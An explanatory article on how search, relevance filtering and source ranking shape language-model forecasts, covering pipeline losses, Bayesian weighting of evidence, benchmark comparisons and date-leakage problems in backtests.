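# How search and source ranking shape the forecasts of language models

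## How does a language model turn a question into a forecast, and where does evidence drop out?

There are two broad kinds of forecast. A statistical forecast uses a mathematical model to extend a series of numbers, such as monthly inflation. A judgmental forecast is a probability that someone gives an event after reading the news, looking up how similar cases went and weighing the arguments. Elections, ceasefires and product launches mostly call for judgment because few clean data series exist for them. In the last few years, researchers have used large language models to make judgmental forecasts. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from enormous collections of it.

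A language model used for forecasting seldom relies only on what it learned in training. In a process called retrieval, software around the model searches the web or a news archive, selects some of the results and adds them to the model's input. The model then reasons from both its training and the retrieved text. A fact missing from both can't affect the forecast, however well the model reasons.

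### Questions and scores

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where people submit probabilities, and Polymarket, where they trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, publish their questions in a fixed form. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reprints a typical question from Metaculus: "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?" A paragraph of background explained that SpaceX had its launch licence and that a frozen valve had stopped an attempt on 17 April. The question also came with resolution criteria, the rules that settle what counts as a Yes. The rocket had to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 30 April, regardless of what it did afterwards. The criteria therefore also determine which facts are evidence, so valve trouble is relevant to this question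 but doubts about reaching orbit are not.

When the question opened, the crowd forecast, the platform's combined probability from all its forecasters, was 72.5%. Starship lifted off on 20 April. Forecast accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The crowd scored (0.725 − 1)², or about 0.076. If the rocket had not launched that month, the same forecast would have scored 0.725², or about 0.526. A single score means little, since even a good forecaster who gives 72.5% should expect the event not to happen 27.5% of the time, so researchers average over hundreds of questions. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

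### Why the model has to search

A language model is trained on text collected up to some date, called its knowledge cutoff, and has little or no information about later events. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's documentation page for the model of that name, defines the cutoff as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Fable 5.1's cutoff is June 2026, three months before its release on 1 September 2026. By September 2027, its training data will lack more than a year of news, and Anthropic plans to keep the model running until at least then.

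The cutoff is also blurry. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of February 2025, but it was trained on text up to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* A model's knowledge evidently thins out before the end of its training data. Halawi and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4 with an April 2023 cutoff about 20 major events from just before that date, and it got all 20 right. When asked about 20 events from the following summer, it either answered that it didn't know or made something up.

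Almost all forecasting questions concern events after a model's training cutoff, and recent news can settle them. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater, gives the example of a prediction market on whether the AI model Grok 4 would come out before the end of 2025. On 27 June 2025 Elon Musk announced a release just after 4 July, and the market's implied probability jumped to between 95% and 99%. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, had a training cutoff of 31 May 2024, so nothing it remembered from training could have substituted for that announcement.

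### A pipeline and its losses

The system that Halawi and colleagues built is old by now. It ran on versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and on 914 test questions its Brier score was 0.179, against 0.149 for the human crowd (lower is better). Some evidence can be lost at every stage, and this system is still the best place to see the stages separately because its builders documented the settings of each one.

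GPT-4 first writes six search queries based on the question and its background, and the system adds the question itself. Any consideration that the queries don't cover is lost before the search begins. Halawi and colleagues noticed this early on. With their first prompt, the model went straight to polls for election questions, so they added a second prompt that has it generate sub-questions, such as ones about campaign finance, before it writes the queries.

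The system then sends the queries to two news services, NewsCatcher and Google News. For each query, it takes the top ten articles from each service, using the service's default ranking, and limits them to English articles published between the day the question opened and the day of the forecast. Each of these settings is sensible, but each excludes some evidence. The system misses articles ranked eleventh or lower, a local paper's report on a strike in Brazil if nobody covered it in English, and anything published the week before the question opened. A news search can also miss the fact that bills of a certain type rarely pass, because newspapers have little reason to report this in any given week.

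Next, the cheaper GPT-3.5-Turbo rates each article's relevance to the question from 1 to 6, and the system drops any article rated 3 or lower. To save money, the rater gets only the title and the first 250 words. Halawi and colleagues tested this shortcut on 169 articles from 15 questions, using GPT-4's ratings of the full text as the standard. It kept 73% of the articles that GPT-4 judged relevant and dropped the rest. The sample is small, and the standard is itself a model's judgment. News stories tend to open with the event and leave complications for later, so the shortcut probably misses complications most often. The rater is also instructed to give a 1 to any text that is a paywall notice or an error message, so the system can drop a relevant article because it failed to retrieve the text.

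GPT-3.5-Turbo then summarizes each remaining article in at most 100 words. Its prompt includes the question and instructions to keep whatever would help answer it, but a summary this short has room for few details, and if it drops an "unless", a conditional threat can read as a plan. The wording of the prompt seems to matter. Of five summary prompts that Halawi and colleagues tried, the best led to a Brier score of 0.193 and the second best to 0.201, though they report no error bars for the difference. The fifteen most relevant summaries go to the forecasting model. Since a search could return more than fifty articles, the model may receive summaries of fewer than a third of them.

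In the reasoning step, the model restates the question, lists a few reasons for No and a few for Yes, rates the strength of each, and writes down an initial probability. It then checks that number for over- or underconfidence, with a reminder to consider the base rate (how often events of this kind have happened before), and gives a final answer. Evidence that the search has found can still get lost at this step. One question was whether Kevin McCarthy, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, would resign his seat by 30 November 2023. On the last day, the search returned articles from that day stating that he had made no announcement. The crowd's forecast had fallen to 1%, but the system answered 20%. Halawi and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught the model to hedge.

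Finally, the system combines six forecasts, three from GPT-4 under different instructions and three from a version of GPT-4 that Halawi and colleagues had trained further on successful forecasts. It averages them after halving the weight of whichever one lies furthest from the median. Averaging cancels errors that differ from run to run but not errors that all the runs share, and all six work from the same summaries. The halving can also reduce the influence of evidence that only one run took seriously. If five runs give 50% and a sixth gives 15% because it alone gave weight to a catch in the story, the plain average is 44% and the system's is 47%.

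### When the model runs its own search

This design uses one-shot retrieval, in which a fixed set of queries runs once and the model gets the results. The results cannot prompt another search, so if a summary mentions a court hearing next Tuesday, the system does not run a new search for it.

In agentic search, the model chooses its own queries and writes new ones after reading earlier results. *TimeSeek* (2026), a test of ten models on prediction-market questions, uses about the simplest version. The model chooses whether to search or predict, and the program runs each search and returns to that choice until the model produces a forecast. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), each search returns one to five news articles, and the model may search again with different words. Commercial tools now work in much the same way. OpenAI's web search tool lets a reasoning model refine its searches as it reads,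 open pages and search within them. Alur and colleagues compared agentic search with a one-shot version that used about three queries, and the agentic version was more accurate with both search providers they tried.

Agentic search fixes the missing follow-up, but it can still lose evidence. What the model reads first shapes what it looks for next, so two runs on the same question can end with different evidence. Alur and colleagues found single runs unstable, and they list missing "a key piece of information" among the causes. The model also decides when to stop without knowing what the next query would have found. Searching for longer doesn't fully solve the problem. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes how stale and redundant results pile up during a long search and crowd the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take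 in at once.

Some designs condense the evidence for this reason. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, has the model keep a running "belief state" made up of a probability and a structured summary of the evidence so far. *Hindcast* (2026), a test that draws its evidence from Reddit, uses one stage to search and write an evidence report and a second to turn the report into a forecast. As with the hundred-word summary, a fact that the report omits is unlikely to affect the forecast.

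### Salience and diagnosticity

Here, a consideration is any fact or argument that should raise or lower the probability of an event. Its salience is how prominent it is in what the model reads, which depends on whether it appears at all, how near the top it appears, and how many articles include it. Every step above that comes before the reasoning is a salience channel, because it makes some considerations prominent and leaves others out.

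Diagnosticity is how much a consideration should count, and the likelihood ratio measures it exactly. The ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event will not. Evidence with a ratio of 3 is three times as probable if the event will happen as if it will not. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is worthless, however widely it is reported. If chief executives sound confident about their mergers whether or not the mergers go through, a confident interview has a ratio near 1, but it will still get a high relevance rating because it is about the merger. A regulatory filing may have a ratio of 1/10, which makes it strong evidence against the merger, and still appear on the third page of search results or not at all.

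Likelihood ratios combine by a simple rule, which is Bayes' theorem written in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so that 15% becomes 0.15/0.85, or about 0.176. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

The prior odds are the odds before reading anything, and each item read has its own likelihood ratio. The rule assumes that the items are independent given the outcome, which means that once you know whether the event happens, one item tells you nothing more about the others. News often violates this assumption. If two papers print the same agency report, and that report has a likelihood ratio of 3, a reader who multiplies the odds by 3 for each paper counts the same evidence twice.

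Language models do not usually calculate this way. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) includes a forecast by GPT-5.4 in which it retrieves evidence, weighs it in prose and then states a probability without explicitly deriving it. Even Murphy, whose system updates a probability as it goes, calls the updates "Bayesian-inspired" rather than exact. We use the formula as a benchmark, imagining a model that reasons perfectly to see how selection alone can affect its forecast.

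In an invented example, a model is asked whether a parliament will pass a certain bill by the end of the year. Of comparable bills at this stage, 15% pass in time. This bill's chances are better because the prime minister has endorsed it (likelihood ratio 3) and a committee has sent it to the full chamber (2). They are worse because few sitting days remain before the recess (1/2) and two members of the governing coalition have told a regional paper that they will vote against it (1/3). The endorsement and the committee vote are headlines, but the other two facts are in a parliamentary calendar and in a paper that few search tools rank highly.

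| What the model reads | Calculation | Posterior odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 0.176 | 0.176 | 15% |
| Endorsement and committee vote | 0.176 × 3 × 2 | 1.059 | 51% |
| Calendar and coalition rebels | 0.176 × 1/2 × 1/3 | 0.029 | 3% |
| All four | 0.176 × 3 × 2 × 1/2 × 1/3 | 0.176 | 15% |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but the forecast ranges from 3% to 51% depending only on which evidence is selected. In this example, the model that reads nothing does as well as the one that reads everything, and both do better than a model that reads half. If 15% is the true frequency for bills in this position, a forecast of 15% has an expected Brier score of about 0.128. The 51% forecast has an expected score of 0.260, which is slightly worse than guessing 50% without reading anything.

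A perfect reasoner would know that searches favour headlines and would discount the good news accordingly. For a language model to do the same, its likelihood ratio would have to describe the whole event "this search returned these two articles and not the others", which requires knowing how likely the search was to find reports of rebels if there were any.

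## How much does the forecast depend on what the search returns?

In the invented example of the parliamentary bill, a model that read nothing forecast as well as one that read everything. Early tests on real questions gave similar results. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) ran 17 language models, some with news retrieval, on a benchmark (a standard test) built from forecasting platforms' questions and public datasets. According to Alur and colleagues, the best forecaster among them worked without search, and adding search made the forecasts less accurate. They also report that Schoenegger and colleagues compared a group of twelve models with human forecasters in 2024 and found no evidence that internet access helped.

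Those results come from older models. The strongest in the ForecastBench test were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and even with news retrieval they only roughly matched the median answer in a survey of ordinary people. Schoenegger's tournament also had few questions, as Karger and colleagues point out, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The questions also gave the news little to do. A program writes most of ForecastBench's questions by filling in a template from a dataset, for example whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. In the 498-question version that Alur and colleagues later used, only 76 questions came from forecasting platforms. One of the others asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, and a model that remembers this needs no news to answer.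 (OpenAI's o3 gave 97%, and he kept it.)

### Weak search and strong search

Alur and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with o3, testing their one-shot and agentic searches against no search. They switched off the later stages of their system so that only the search differed. They do not name the two commercial providers.

| Search | Brier score | Gain over no search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1230 | – |
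| Provider B, one-shot | 0.1217 | 0.0013 |
| Provider B, agentic | 0.1182 | 0.0048 |
| Provider A, one-shot | 0.1174 | 0.0056 |
| Provider A, agentic | 0.1140 | 0.0090 |

The weakest search barely improved the forecasts. Alur and colleagues argue that this explains the earlier findings, because the 2024 studies used similar one-shot search. That is plausible, but it's only part of an explanation. The model had also changed. A model from 2024 might have made poor use of even the best search results, and this experiment didn't test that. The 2024 tests had also given the models the crowd's forecast on platform questions, which already reflects much of the news. And the best result in the table is partly due to Bridgewater's own collection of news articles, which the system searched alongside provider A.

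These rows have no error bars. For comparison, the complete Bridgewater system beat a panel of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) by 0.0034 on the same questions, and a gap of that size would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Two versions of one system tend to make the same mistakes, so comparing them is less noisy, but the 0.0013 difference could well be due to chance.

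How much is 0.009? For an ideal forecaster, one that draws the correct probability from whatever it has read, the answer is exact:

expected gain in Brier score = average of (forecast after reading − forecast before)²

Suppose such a forecaster starts at 30%, and a search will move it to 60% with probability 0.4 or to 10% with probability 0.6. Its expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 before the search and 0.4 × (0.6 × 0.4) + 0.6 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.15 afterwards. The gain is 0.06, which matches the formula's 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2². By the same formula, a gain of 0.009 would correspond to evidence that typically moved the ideal forecaster's forecast by 9 or 10 percentage points.

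Real models' forecasts can move much further than that without becoming more accurate. In the example of the bill, two headlines moved the forecast from 15% to 51% and made it worse. The accuracy gained from search is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the forecasts depend on it. If the changes that improve forecasts and the changes that worsen them cancel out, the average score hardly changes even though individual forecasts change a lot.

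Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. In the same report, Alur and colleagues correct for this with a fixed formula that moves every final probability away from 50%. The formula uses no news, and it lowered the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. On this benchmark, their best search improved the score by about 1.4 times as much as the formula did.

The gain from search looks larger where news matters more. On the 76 platform questions alone, with market prices withheld, search lowered the score from 0.116 to 0.085. However, the 0.085 seems to come from the complete system, so it probably also reflects some of that arithmetic.

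### Why the effect was so much larger on live markets

The questions in the table had already resolved, so the search results could have included articles from after the forecast date. To rule this out, Alur and colleagues also forecast events that had not happened yet. Each night from 15 to 21 August 2025, they drew 250 questions at random from about 1,500 open prediction markets and ran the system with and without search. The system had no access to market prices in either case.

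By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. On those, the system scored 0.1002 with search, equivalent to putting 68% on the correct answer every time, and 0.3609 without search, equivalent to putting 40% on it. On ForecastBench, the same conversion gives 66% with the best search and 65% without search.

Alur and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two tests, but the dates may explain most of it. The ForecastBench questions require a forecast as of 21 July 2024, about seven weeks after o3's stated knowledge cutoff of 31 May 2024. By August 2025 the model was more than 14 months out of date. (An appendix to the report gives the cutoff as October 2023, which would add seven months to both gaps.) After seven weeks, a model's information about who holds which office and which bills are under debate is still current. After 14 months, it may be wrong about the circumstances on which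 the question is based.

The live questions were also more newsworthy, because the selection kept politics, economics and technology and dropped sports and weather. When a market closes within days of the forecast, the news often already points to its outcome. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, found that forecasts on their live benchmark, Prophet Arena, generally improved as the resolution approached. They excluded all forecasts from the last three hours because those depend mostly on access to fresh information. Fresh information also matters for forecasts on the 64 markets, though less than in those last three hours.

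These markets may also be biased toward surprises that came true. A market on whether something will happen by December can close in August only if the thing has happened, so markets that close early include too many such surprises. A model without search sensibly gives most sudden events a low probability, and it scores badly on each one that happens. This could help explain why the model without search scored 0.3609, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% to everything. Of the total gap of 0.261, then, 0.111 is what that model lost by being confident and wrong, a loss it could have avoided without searching. The remaining 0.150 is a fairer estimate of how much the search improved the score on these markets.

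The sample of 64 questions is also small. A single forecast of 95% on an event that doesn't happen adds 0.014 to the average score, which is more than the difference between the system with search (0.1002) and the market price (0.1111). Alur and colleagues accept that they can't tell those two apart. The gap of 0.261 between search and no search is much more reliable. Each question contributes between −1 and 1 to it, so even with the greatest possible scatter the standard error is about 0.12, a little less than half the gap. Search probably does improve the forecasts, but in that worst case the true gap could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.50. The calculation also treats the markets as independent. If one court ruling or central-bank meeting settled several of them, the 64 questions provide less information than 64 independent ones would.

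The open markets give a larger sample but a weaker test, because they have no outcomes yet and the forecasts can only be compared with the market price. Across 1,750 forecasts, the average squared distance from the price was 0.091 without search and 0.052 with it, which means the typical distance fell from about 30 percentage points to about 23. Getting closer to the price is an improvement if the price is a good estimate, but a model could also get closer by reading the opinions that the traders had read. The effective sample is also probably smaller than 1,750, since the same market could come up on several nights.

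All of these numbers come from Bridgewater, an investment firm, testing its own system with unnamed search providers and a private news collection, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly. The firm does report unflattering results. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from prediction markets, its system scored 0.126, worse than the market price's 0.111. Evidence from another source that search helps would still be welcome.

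### An open test, and sources that hurt

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), an academic study with public code and data, tested whether retrieved news articles improve forecasts. Models answered questions without a list of possible answers, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The articles came from a fixed archive of a million, cut into short passages, rather than from a live search engine. For each question, the program gave the model the five passages closest in meaning to the question. It used only articles published at least a month before the resolution date. Accuracy rose by "9 - 18%" across models of different makes and sizes, and adding more than five passages did not improve it further.

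The 9% rise could be in percentage points or relative to the earlier accuracy. With only 207 questions, any one accuracy figure has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points. A rise of 9 points would stand out clearly from that error, but a relative rise of 9%, from an accuracy of 20% to just under 22%, would not. The agreement between models is reassuring, but less so because they answered the same questions.

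This test puts retrieval at a disadvantage in one way, because most of the relevant news appears in the month before an event. It favors retrieval in another, because a language model wrote the questions from articles in *The Guardian*, so every question is about something a newspaper chose to report. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Open-ended questions may also benefit from retrieval in a way that yes-or-no questions don't, because an article that names the likely candidates gives the model possible answers it would otherwise have to guess.

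Yang and colleagues also found that adding search results improved the average Brier score, on a sample of 100 events from Prophet Arena. One search agent, built on GPT-4o, collects articles about each event, and every model gets the same collection. The benefit seemed larger in politics than in sports or entertainment, and for some events the articles made the forecasts worse.

Their worst result for search comes from a test on past events. They took 100 events from the prediction market Kalshi that had closed before October 2023, early enough that every model could have been trained on them. The models answered once from memory alone and once with articles that a search had found. Answering with the articles should have been easy, because the outcomes were already public and the search only had to find a page that stated them. The articles did help with widely covered events, such as large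 moves in a stock index. But on the events that the models remembered worst, their answers were often even worse with the articles. Chance should, if anything, have improved these answers, since questions picked for bad results tend to do better on a second attempt.

The problems arose with fine-grained numbers, such as financial indicators and approval ratings on a particular date. Joe Biden's approval rating changed from day to day in 2023, and a search for its value on 30 August will bring up relevant pages with other dates, pollsters and averages. Yang and colleagues suggest that the overlapping numbers confuse the model, which is likely, though they didn't test this separately. The test measured recall, so it doesn't show how often sources make a real forecast worse. But forecasts can fail in the same way, when the search returns pages that nearly match the question and the model takes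 a number from one of them as the answer.

Yang and colleagues also describe two forecasts of the price of bitcoin, made five days apart in July 2025. The questions were the same except for the date. The articles improved the forecasts on one day and worsened them on the other, though the paper contradicts itself about which. In the list of articles for 4 July, one page describes bitcoin as struggling to get past $70,000, while another has it trading at $107,024 two days earlier. Several entries are the output of automatic price-prediction sites, and one reports a prediction by ChatGPT. Yang and colleagues blame the quality of the sources for the difference between the two days, but with only one outcome on each day, it could equally have been luck.

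### The same articles, different forecasts

A forecast depends on the model as well as on the articles it is given. Before a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal in June 2025, Yang and colleagues gave their models the same ten articles and the same market prices. GPT-4o put Madrid's chance of winning at 70% and raised the chance of a draw to 20%, because Madrid had a new coach and an uncertain line-up. Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the same problems but gave more weight to the injury of Al Hilal's striker, and put Madrid's chance at 79%.

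Yang and colleagues go further and argue that once models are good at extracting evidence, progress depends mainly on better reasoning. They had another language model grade each forecast's rationale out of 5. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored nearly the same on their use of sources (3.69 and 3.57), but GPT-5 scored much higher on combining the evidence (4.14 against 3.19), and its forecasts were more accurate. But every model read the same articles, so the experiment can show which model reasons best from them, not how much the forecasts would have improved with better evidence. Alur and colleagues similarly object that Prophet Arena, by fixing the sources, removes what is arguably the most critical part of the task. Their own table has the opposite limitation, since it varies the search but uses only one model.

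### Right without the evidence

All these experiments measure the quality of a search by the accuracy of the forecasts that follow it. This is reasonable over many questions but can be badly misleading on a single one. For example, a bot and a professional forecaster might both forecast whether a podcast that now ranks far below the top ten of a chart will be in the top ten at the end of the month. The bot's search misses the current ranking, and the bot forecasts 80%. The professional has seen the ranking and forecasts 1%. If the podcast makes the top ten, the bot gets a Brier score of 0.04 and the professional gets 0.98, so the bot scores better (lower is better) despite its worse search.

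It would be odd to conclude that the bot had searched well. It missed a relevant fact and still got the better score.

The outcome is evidence against the professional's forecast of 1%. Events with that probability happen about once in 100 tries, so either this was a rare accident or 1% was too low. But to judge the search, we would need to know what probability a good forecaster would have given with all the evidence, including the ranking. If it was above 40.5%, halfway between the two forecasts, the bot's 80% was the better answer in expectation. If it was 10%, the bot was far off and got lucky. A single outcome is compatible with both. Real examples also need some caution, because a few out of hundreds of confident forecasts will fail, and people remember those.

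Comparing forecasters on more questions would show fairly quickly which one is better. Suppose the full evidence on a question supports 10%, and a bot that has missed half of it answers 80%. The event will happen one time in ten, and when it does, the bot will score better on that question than a forecaster who correctly said 10%. Over ten independent questions of this kind, the bot's chance of having the better average score is about 0.2%.

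## Can tests on past questions measure what retrieval contributes?

Most of the scores in the previous section come from backtests, which use questions that have already resolved and limit the system to information from before a chosen date. A backtest takes hours, whereas a live test on next year's election takes a year. But a backtest works only if the model reads what a search on the chosen date would have returned. Ordinary search engines offer only a date filter, which runs the search today and drops results that carry a later date.

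Write t for the chosen date and T for today. The test needs

search engine as of t, applied to the web as of t

but the filter gives

search engine as of T, applied to the web as of T, minus pages dated after t

The text of the pages, their listed dates and the search engine's selection can all be wrong. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) point out in *ForecastGym* that the date filter can admit a page that was rewritten after t but kept its early date, and can exclude an undated page that was publicly available at the time. Only 36.8% of the documents they collected had a publication date, and 6.7% of those dates were later than the day their program retrieved the document.

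### How later information gets through

The most obvious way for later information to get past a date filter is through updated pages. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for evidence on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, with the filter set to November 2021. The filter let through a database of missile tests that first appeared in 2017 and that its publisher updated through 2023. Live data on a page has the same effect. When Alur and colleagues asked a search tool about the shares of the fashion company Tapestry as of 21 July 2024, it returned a July 2025 price from a stock widget.

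Sometimes an article contains nothing from after the cutoff, but the rest of the page does. For the same missile question, the search found a 2016 article on a page that also listed related articles, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. A program that saves the whole page also saves this list.

The date printed on a page can be wrong, so checking it doesn't solve the problem. El Lahib and colleagues found a page that gave its last update as 2020 but stated that Finland joined NATO in 2023.

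The hardest leaks to catch come from what a page omits. One question, opened in October 2021, was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025 that listed no war. A model can infer from this that the answer is no, even though no sentence on the page states it.

### What the leaks do to the score

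To find out how common this is, El Lahib and colleagues took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments. A language model wrote 10 to 20 queries for each question, and they collected about 100 pages per question from Google, with the date filter set to the day the question opened. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then graded every page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer). On Google, 71% of questions had at least one page graded 3 or 4, and 41% had a page that revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. In a sample of 134 pages, gpt-oss-120b's grades matched human grades on 76%, and most mismatches were small.

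Even one page in a hundred that states the outcome can affect a test. A forecasting system reads only some of the pages it finds, but a relevance filter will probably keep that one because it is about as relevant to the question as a page can be.

The paper also measures how leaks affect forecasts, using 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. With no documents, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.244. With only leak-free pages it scored 0.242, and with only the pages graded 3 or 4 it scored 0.108 (0.10 in the abstract). A researcher who trusted the date filter could conclude that retrieval had improved the score by more than 0.13, when the leak-free pages had improved it by 0.002.

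Neither number applies directly to an ordinary backtest. The search had found a page revealing the answer for each of the 93 questions, so the average question would show less inflation. The model also read the leaked pages on their own, about five per question, whereas in a real backtest they would be mixed in with dozens of clean ones. The 0.002 probably understates what a search limited to information available at the time would have contributed, because dropping every page with later information also drops the older information on it. The missile database, for example, would have been good evidence in November 2021.

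Tao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, because they had saved search results while the questions were still open. In September 2026 they began collecting results for 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi. After the markets settled, they repeated the queries for 60 of the questions with each search provider's date filter on. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash then forecast from the saved results and from the new ones.

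| Evidence | Questions whose results all but state the outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved while the question was open | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper (Google results), date-filtered | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, date-filtered | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, date-filtered | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% in the top row are mostly false alarms or cases where the answer was already public. Of the three improvements, only the one with Serper could be due to chance. Exa's filter removed every result that Exa had dated after the cutoff, but it let through the undated results, which were 61% of the total.

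On the full set of 144 settled questions, the market price scored 0.176 and Gemini, with the saved evidence, scored 0.218. Gemini therefore trailed the market, but a backtest with Tavily or Exa would have made it appear to win easily. Most of the 60 questions were about sports and culture, where the leak is often a final score, so political questions may leak less. Still, these leaks appeared after only weeks. El Lahib and colleagues found later information on 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and 27% for questions from 2025, so using recent questions reduces leaks but doesn't eliminate them.

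### Why Bridgewater found so little leakage

Alur and colleagues audited their own backtest on ForecastBench and found far less leakage. A language model read 4,411 responses from their search tools and flagged 236 as possible leaks. After checking 502 responses by hand, they estimated that about 1.65% of all responses contained information from after the forecast date. Removing everything flagged raised the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. In a harsher check, they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had five or more flags, and the score rose to 0.1166, a change of 0.55%.

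The estimated leak rate of 1.65% is probably too low. Flagged responses made up 16% of the hand-checked sample but only 5% of the whole set, so the sample seems to overrepresent them, and the estimate doesn't correct for this. Of the 421 unflagged responses in the sample, 9 contained leaks. At that rate, the 4,175 unflagged responses in the whole set would contain about 89 leaks, not the 26 that Alur and colleagues estimate, and the overall leak rate would be about 3%. Nine cases are too few for a precise figure, but if this one is roughly right, removing the flagged responses left about two-thirds of the leaks in place.

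The change of 0.0007 is under 1% of the score but about 8% of what search contributed, since the best search in the previous section improved the score by only 0.0090. Leaks of the kind this audit caught therefore can't explain most of the benefit of search.

One team found leaks on 71% of questions and another found them in 1.65% of responses, but much of the difference comes from what they counted. If 1.65% of items leak, and leaks are independent, a question with 100 items has an 81% chance of at least one leak. (Real leaks cluster on certain questions, so the true share would be lower.) Even on the 93 questions that El Lahib and colleagues chose because they leaked, only about 5% of pages had a grade of 3 or 4. Pages and search responses aren't quite the same unit, but the two audits' leak rates per item are much closer than 71% and 1.65%.

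The safeguards differed too. Alur and colleagues blocked pages that kept leaking, such as stock-price histories and the Wikipedia biographies of chess players, whereas El Lahib and colleagues tested the date filter by itself. The type of question probably also matters. Many ForecastBench questions ask whether a number will be higher on a particular day, and later articles are unlikely to mention that exact number. But almost any later article about North Korea's missiles could settle the question about a launch.

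A low leak rate in one audit doesn't show that a search tool will leak as rarely with a different model or different questions. Alur and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-120b on their harder benchmark of prediction-market questions, where it scored 0.1076, better than the market price. They found that 17.09% of its news queries had leaked, affecting 57% of the benchmark, and dismissed the score as "a mirage". Both the model and the questions differed from those in the main audit, so it's unclear which caused the higher leak rate.

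### Ranking with hindsight

Even if a backtest removed every page containing later information, it would still use today's search engine. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that Google does not revert to its 2022 algorithm when someone asks for results from 2022. Pages that became important later may therefore rank higher than they did at the time, a hypothesis the paper credits to the writer Gwern Branwen.

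Their evidence is a set of examples. A search for "wuhan", restricted to before December 2018, prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "October 7", restricted to before 2022, returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the Hamas attack that made the date well known happened in 2023. For comparison, they searched for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, and got mostly neutral results about the date. These examples are suggestive, but Paleka and colleagues couldn't see how Google would have ranked the same pages at the time, and they didn't measure the effect on forecasts.

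The effect could be large. In the invented example of the bill, the model forecasts a 51% chance of passage based on the endorsement and the committee vote, but 26% if it also finds the regional paper's report on the coalition rebels. Suppose a search at the time had a 20% chance of finding that report. If the bill then failed, journalists would have gone back to the report and linked to it, and today's engine might find it 80% of the time. If the bill passed, the report stayed obscure and the chance is still 20%. If such bills pass 15% of the time, the model's expected Brier score is 0.236 in live use and 0.136 in the backtest, even though every page it read was old enough and none had changed.

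An audit that looks for later facts on the page can't detect this, and checking whether the model cites such facts doesn't help either.

### What the alternatives cost

One option is to keep the live web and screen it better. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) puts a language model between the search tools and the forecaster to block pages that postdate the cutoff or reveal the answer. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combines screened live search with an offline archive. Retrieval improved the Brier scores of all eight models tested on its 287 questions. This consistency suggests that retrieval helps, but it is weaker evidence of how much, because the screened pages are still ranked as they are today.

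Screening can also distort the evidence by removing too much. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an article that pointed to the wrong outcome until its publisher corrected it. A forecaster at the time would have read the misleading version, but in the backtest the filter discards the article, which makes the forecaster look better than it is.

It is also hard to know whether a screen has removed every leak. *LEAP* (2026) compared page timestamps with the cutoff, looked for phrases that suggested hindsight, and found no leaks, but these checks can miss some. A page written after the cutoff would pass the first check if its timestamp were wrong. If that page were a timeline that listed no war, it could pass both checks and still reveal that no war had occurred.

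A frozen archive avoids the problem of updated pages if its dates record when each page was saved. A page saved on 1 March can't contain news from April, but a page published on 1 March and downloaded later might. In *FutureSim* (2026), a replay of events from January to March 2026, agents can open only articles published on or before the simulated date, so whether they can see later information depends on when the text was saved.

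The archive can also return only the pages its makers saved, and it needs its own search engine to rank them. El Lahib and colleagues describe a benchmark from FutureSearch that stores the pages in advance but ranks them with live Google, which lets later events influence the ranking, as its makers acknowledge. Paleka and colleagues suggest using simple word-matching or an older search model instead, but warn that the results may be much worse. A backtest with a poor search engine would understate what a good one contributes.

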